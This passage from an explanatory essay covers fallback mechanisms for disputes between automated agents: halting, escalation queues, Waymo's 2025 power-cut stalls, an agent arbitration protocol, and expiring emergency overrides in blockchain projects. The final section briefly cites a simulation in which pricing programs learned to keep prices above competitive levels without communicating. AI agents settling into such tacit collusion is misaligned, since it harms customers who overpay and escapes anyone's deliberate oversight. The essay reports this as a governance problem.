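Even with a withdrawal limit, someone would have had to decide what to do about The DAO's attacker. The battery's owners face a similar decision when it overheats. They can agree beforehand who will decide and what happens in the meantime.

| Provision | Example for the battery | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The controller disconnects the battery | Stopping is safe |
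| Provisional outcome | Reserves prevail tonight, and the owners settle the matter tomorrow | The owners can reverse tonight's result |
| Escalation | The controller calls an operator | The operator is free to answer in time |
| Emergency power with an expiry date | A named engineer may suspend the rule for 24 hours | Both owners trust the engineer |
| Amendment afterwards | The owners add a temperature limit | The damage is bearable and the conflict may return |

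Halting is the simplest fallback when the rule runs out, and stock exchanges rely on it. But stopping one machine can endanger others, as it did in the Iberian blackout, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

A provisional outcome suits money better than electricity. If the battery wrongly discharges at seven in the evening, its owners can recharge it overnight and settle the difference in cash, but they can't undo a power cut that struck at eight, when the reserve was gone. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by having a third party hold a payment for a week.

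Janz and colleagues suggest layering several safeguards. First, permissions, prohibitions and fixed shares of resources prevent an agent from proposing unsafe actions. A mechanism suited to the type of conflict, such as a priority order or a negotiation, then chooses among the proposed actions. The system tests the chosen action on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before carrying it out. If problems still occur, the system restores the last configuration known to have worked and pages an operator.

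Each layer can make up for gaps in another. A temperature limit would stop the overheating battery even though the half-charge rule ignores heat. If nobody thought to set a temperature limit, the simulation might reveal the danger, but only if the simulated battery heats up as the real one does. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that simulated copies vary in accuracy and may be too slow. They also warn that the last layer is an inefficient way to handle everyday conflicts. Restoring old settings may not help if conditions have changed since, and paging the operator is useless if nobody answers.

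### Why the operator may not answer

Suppose that an operator clears 60 cases an hour on average, one at a time, and that agents send $\lambda$ new cases an hour. The average time from sending a case to getting an answer, in hours, is

$$W = \frac{1}{60 - \lambda}.$$

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random and wait in a single queue, first come, first served. It also assumes that handling times vary randomly around the one-minute average. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to conflicts with a five-minute decision window.

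| New cases an hour | Average time to an answer | Answered within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 92% |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 57% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 34% |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 15% |
| 59 | 1 hour | 8% |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing | Falls towards zero |

A 16 per cent rise, from 50 to 58 cases, makes the average time five times as long. The operator can't use quiet minutes to handle cases that haven't arrived yet, so a chance run of arrivals takes a long time to clear when there is little spare capacity.

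If the control room receives 50 cases an hour, it would need capacity for about 78 an hour to answer 90 per cent of them within five minutes. It would then be idle for roughly a third of the time. A manager who cuts that idle time to save money also makes escalation less dependable. Adding staff would not make a five-second window achievable, because a case takes about a minute even without a queue.

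Conflicts also tend to arrive together. If a fault produces 120 cases in one hour and the operator can resolve only 60, the other 60 will still be waiting at the end of that hour. Once arrivals fall back to 50 an hour, the operator reduces the backlog by only ten an hour, so clearing it takes another six hours.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more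 than 7,000 dark signals that day.

In a filing to its Californian regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars coped well for the first few hours. From about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation far exceeded their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation checks.

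The consequences could still be serious. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo cars also blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (The agency refers to over 1,500 stalled cars, but this is probably Waymo's count of stops.)

The city's emergency services couldn't easily reach the company either. They made 31 calls to its hotline and waited 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the cars were blocking one another. Somebody may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

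Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote employees on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Staffing in December may have been different. Such a ratio can work when cars need help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes many of them request it at once. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests per hour or the rate at which staff answered them, so the case illustrates the queue calculation without testing it.

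Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. In the queue above, cutting requests from 58 to 50 an hour shortens the average time to an answer by four-fifths. But the cars then cross more junctions without a human check, so this is an improvement only if they decide well enough on their own.

The company was still using checks designed for a smaller fleet, and began adapting them after they failed. An organisation can instead decide beforehand when it must review a rule. A control room that reviewed its rule when it reached 48 cases an hour would still be answering in five minutes on average.

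### An arbitrator chosen when the agent is deployed

A disputed payment can usually wait longer for a decision than a car at a junction can. Stone (2026) proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*), a procedure for disputes between AI agents that buy and sell on their owners' behalf. It is an Internet-Draft by one author at the company SwarmSync.AI, and its first version covers only business dealings within the United States.

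Under the proposal, the owner signs an arbitration mandate when deploying the agent. The mandate specifies a pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The owner may replace the mandate later, but transactions already under way stay under the old one, so the owner cannot change the terms after seeing who is likely to win.

The simplest of the three levels of transaction settles at once and allows no disputes. At the other two, an agent may flag a problem, but only an owner can file a dispute, and the payment stays on hold in the meantime. Ordinary code settles questions it can check from the records, such as whether an agent exceeded its authority. Arbitrators decide whether the buyer got what they asked for.

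| | Lower level (up to $1,000) | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Time to raise a dispute | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Arbitrators | AI panel | Human panel |
| Deadline for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Hold on the payment | 7 days | 21 days |

In Stone's example, an agent spends $250 on a hotel room in Portland, Maine, for an owner who wanted Portland, Oregon. The owner had specified only "Portland", so the panel splits the payment, returning $175 to the buyer and giving $75 to the seller.

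Arbitrators can fall behind, as Waymo's staff did, and the draft is inconsistent about what happens then. Its table of deadlines gives the buyer a refund, while a later passage recommends keeping the payment on hold and assigning another panel. The second option is safer because if a missed deadline led to a refund, a dishonest buyer could profit by flooding the panel with disputes.

Stone calls for a 90-day trial before general use. Open questions include whether the mandate will survive a court challenge and whether owners will write instructions precise enough for code to check. SwarmSync would select the arbitrators in the first version, and Stone acknowledges the risk that a single operator could dominate the pool.

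### Emergency powers that expire

Since The DAO, many blockchain projects have given somebody the power to step in during an attack. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compared 52 such interventions.

| Who decides | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people with special keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
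| A council with limited powers | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or broad agreement | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The row for votes contains only five cases, and in some of them people voted on recovering money that somebody else had already frozen, so the last column doesn't show that votes work best in an attack. The differences in speed are more convincing, because organising a vote takes time.

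An expiry date limits how long anyone can abuse an emergency power, but the power may expire while it is still needed. Balancer, a crypto exchange, let its team pause certain pools of money only for a fixed period after launch. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there. The power had expired in older pools, and the attack on them succeeded.

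Elem and Talmon recommend that such a power expire only once the system has passed agreed security tests, and that councils have to seek regular renewal. But renewal can become a habit. They point out that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Holders of such a power can also give it up. After an emergency group at another project, StakeWise, used its power to recover $20.7 million, the team started a vote to renounce that power.

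### Freezing stolen money on Sui

In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the computers that process its transactions, changed a configuration file to reject the attacker's transactions. The change needed no vote and froze about $160 million, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*.

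The validators voted later on whether to take the money back. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) explains that each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the currency that it and its supporters had committed to the network. To pass, the proposal needed yes or no votes from validators with more than half of the stake, and more stake behind yes than no. Voting opened on 27 May and could have lasted a week, but it closed after two days with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour. The change to Sui's software allowed two specified transactions, one for each of the attacker's accounts. The recovered money went to a wallet that required four of six keys to release it. Cetus, the Foundation and an auditing firm held two keys each.

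The best argument for this procedure is that the validators who acted quickly took only a reversible step. They blocked two accounts while everyone else could keep trading, and left the permanent transfer to a slower vote. The DAO's users had a similar pause only by luck.

Critics object to anyone having the power to freeze accounts. The crypto newsletter WuBlockchain argues in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* that validators may in theory ignore the list of blocked accounts that Sui's team publishes, but that most adopt it automatically. If so, a small group can in practice freeze anyone's money. WuBlockchain presents this as its own understanding and gives no count of validators.

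The vote didn't answer that objection, because it was about the recovery, not whether anyone should be able to freeze accounts. The Foundation also wasn't fully neutral. It left its own stake out of the count, but it was going to lend money to Cetus under the recovery plan, so it had a reason to want the vote to pass.

### How easy should an override be?

An emergency power has a cost even if nobody ever uses it, because people trust a system less when somebody can set its rules aside. Elem and Talmon add this to the expected damage from an attack:

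$$\text{expected cost} = S + p\,(T \times L + B),$$

where $S$ is the standing cost of the power, $p$ the probability of an attack, $T$ the time needed to contain it, $L$ the loss per hour and $B$ the disruption that the intervention causes.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year, and an attacker takes $1 million an hour until $20 million is gone. The standing costs below are invented, and the example ignores disruption.

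| Who can intervene | Standing cost | Time needed | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | $300,000 | 30 minutes | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Council | $100,000 | 75 minutes | $125,000 | **$225,000** |
| Vote | $0 | 3 days | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The council is the best choice here, but if the attacker took $10 million an hour, the keyholders would be cheaper, at $800,000 against the council's $1.35 million. Elem and Talmon caution that nobody can estimate the standing cost very confidently, so the formula is more useful for organising the argument than for settling it.

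In the battery example, the option to override the half-charge rule weakens the January agreement. If the cost agent's owner can get the rule set aside with a phone call, the other owner can no longer count on the reserve. But if nobody can set the rule aside, nobody can stop its mistakes.

The owners can ease this trade-off by restricting what an override can do. Suppose the operator may idle the battery for an hour but not discharge it. That is enough to deal with overheating. The cost agent's owner would gain much less from a false alarm, because an idle battery avoids the expense of charging but supplies no power. Curve, another crypto exchange, restricts its emergency committee similarly. According to Elem and Talmon, the committee can stop the issue of new tokens but can't freeze customers' deposits or withdrawals.

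An override that can only stop the system doesn't help when stopping is dangerous. In those cases, whoever holds the override needs the power to choose an action, and the parties have to rely more on who that holder is, on a short time limit and on a review afterwards.

### Disputes between platforms

All these provisions assume that the parties can agree on who holds the power, which is harder when their agents belong to different companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer governance to work as it does in markets, where different institutions hold different powers.

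Part of the difficulty is finding out who is responsible. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes an agent built by one company that passes work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. The harm may come from a combination that no person chose. A Californian law in force since January 2026 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify which of the three companies is responsible. The company that deployed the first agent may not even know that the others took part. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require systems that make such chains traceable. An arbitrator would also need to trace the chain to reach a fair decision.

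Under Stone's proposal, an agent could take part in transactions at the two levels that allow disputes only if its owner had signed an arbitration mandate. Companies on different platforms would then have an arbitrator before a dispute arose, provided both platforms adopted the procedure. Disputes over whether the arrangement itself is valid would still go to an outside legal forum.

Baronchelli also raises the harder case of prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains. An agent's deal binds its owner, so somebody is responsible for each bargain, but nobody chose the overall result. He cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to charge above the competitive price without communicating. Stone's arbitrators could divide one payment between a buyer and a seller, but they would have no obvious way to help a customer who overpaid because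 many agents had learned to keep prices high. The seller in that case may have kept every term of the deal.
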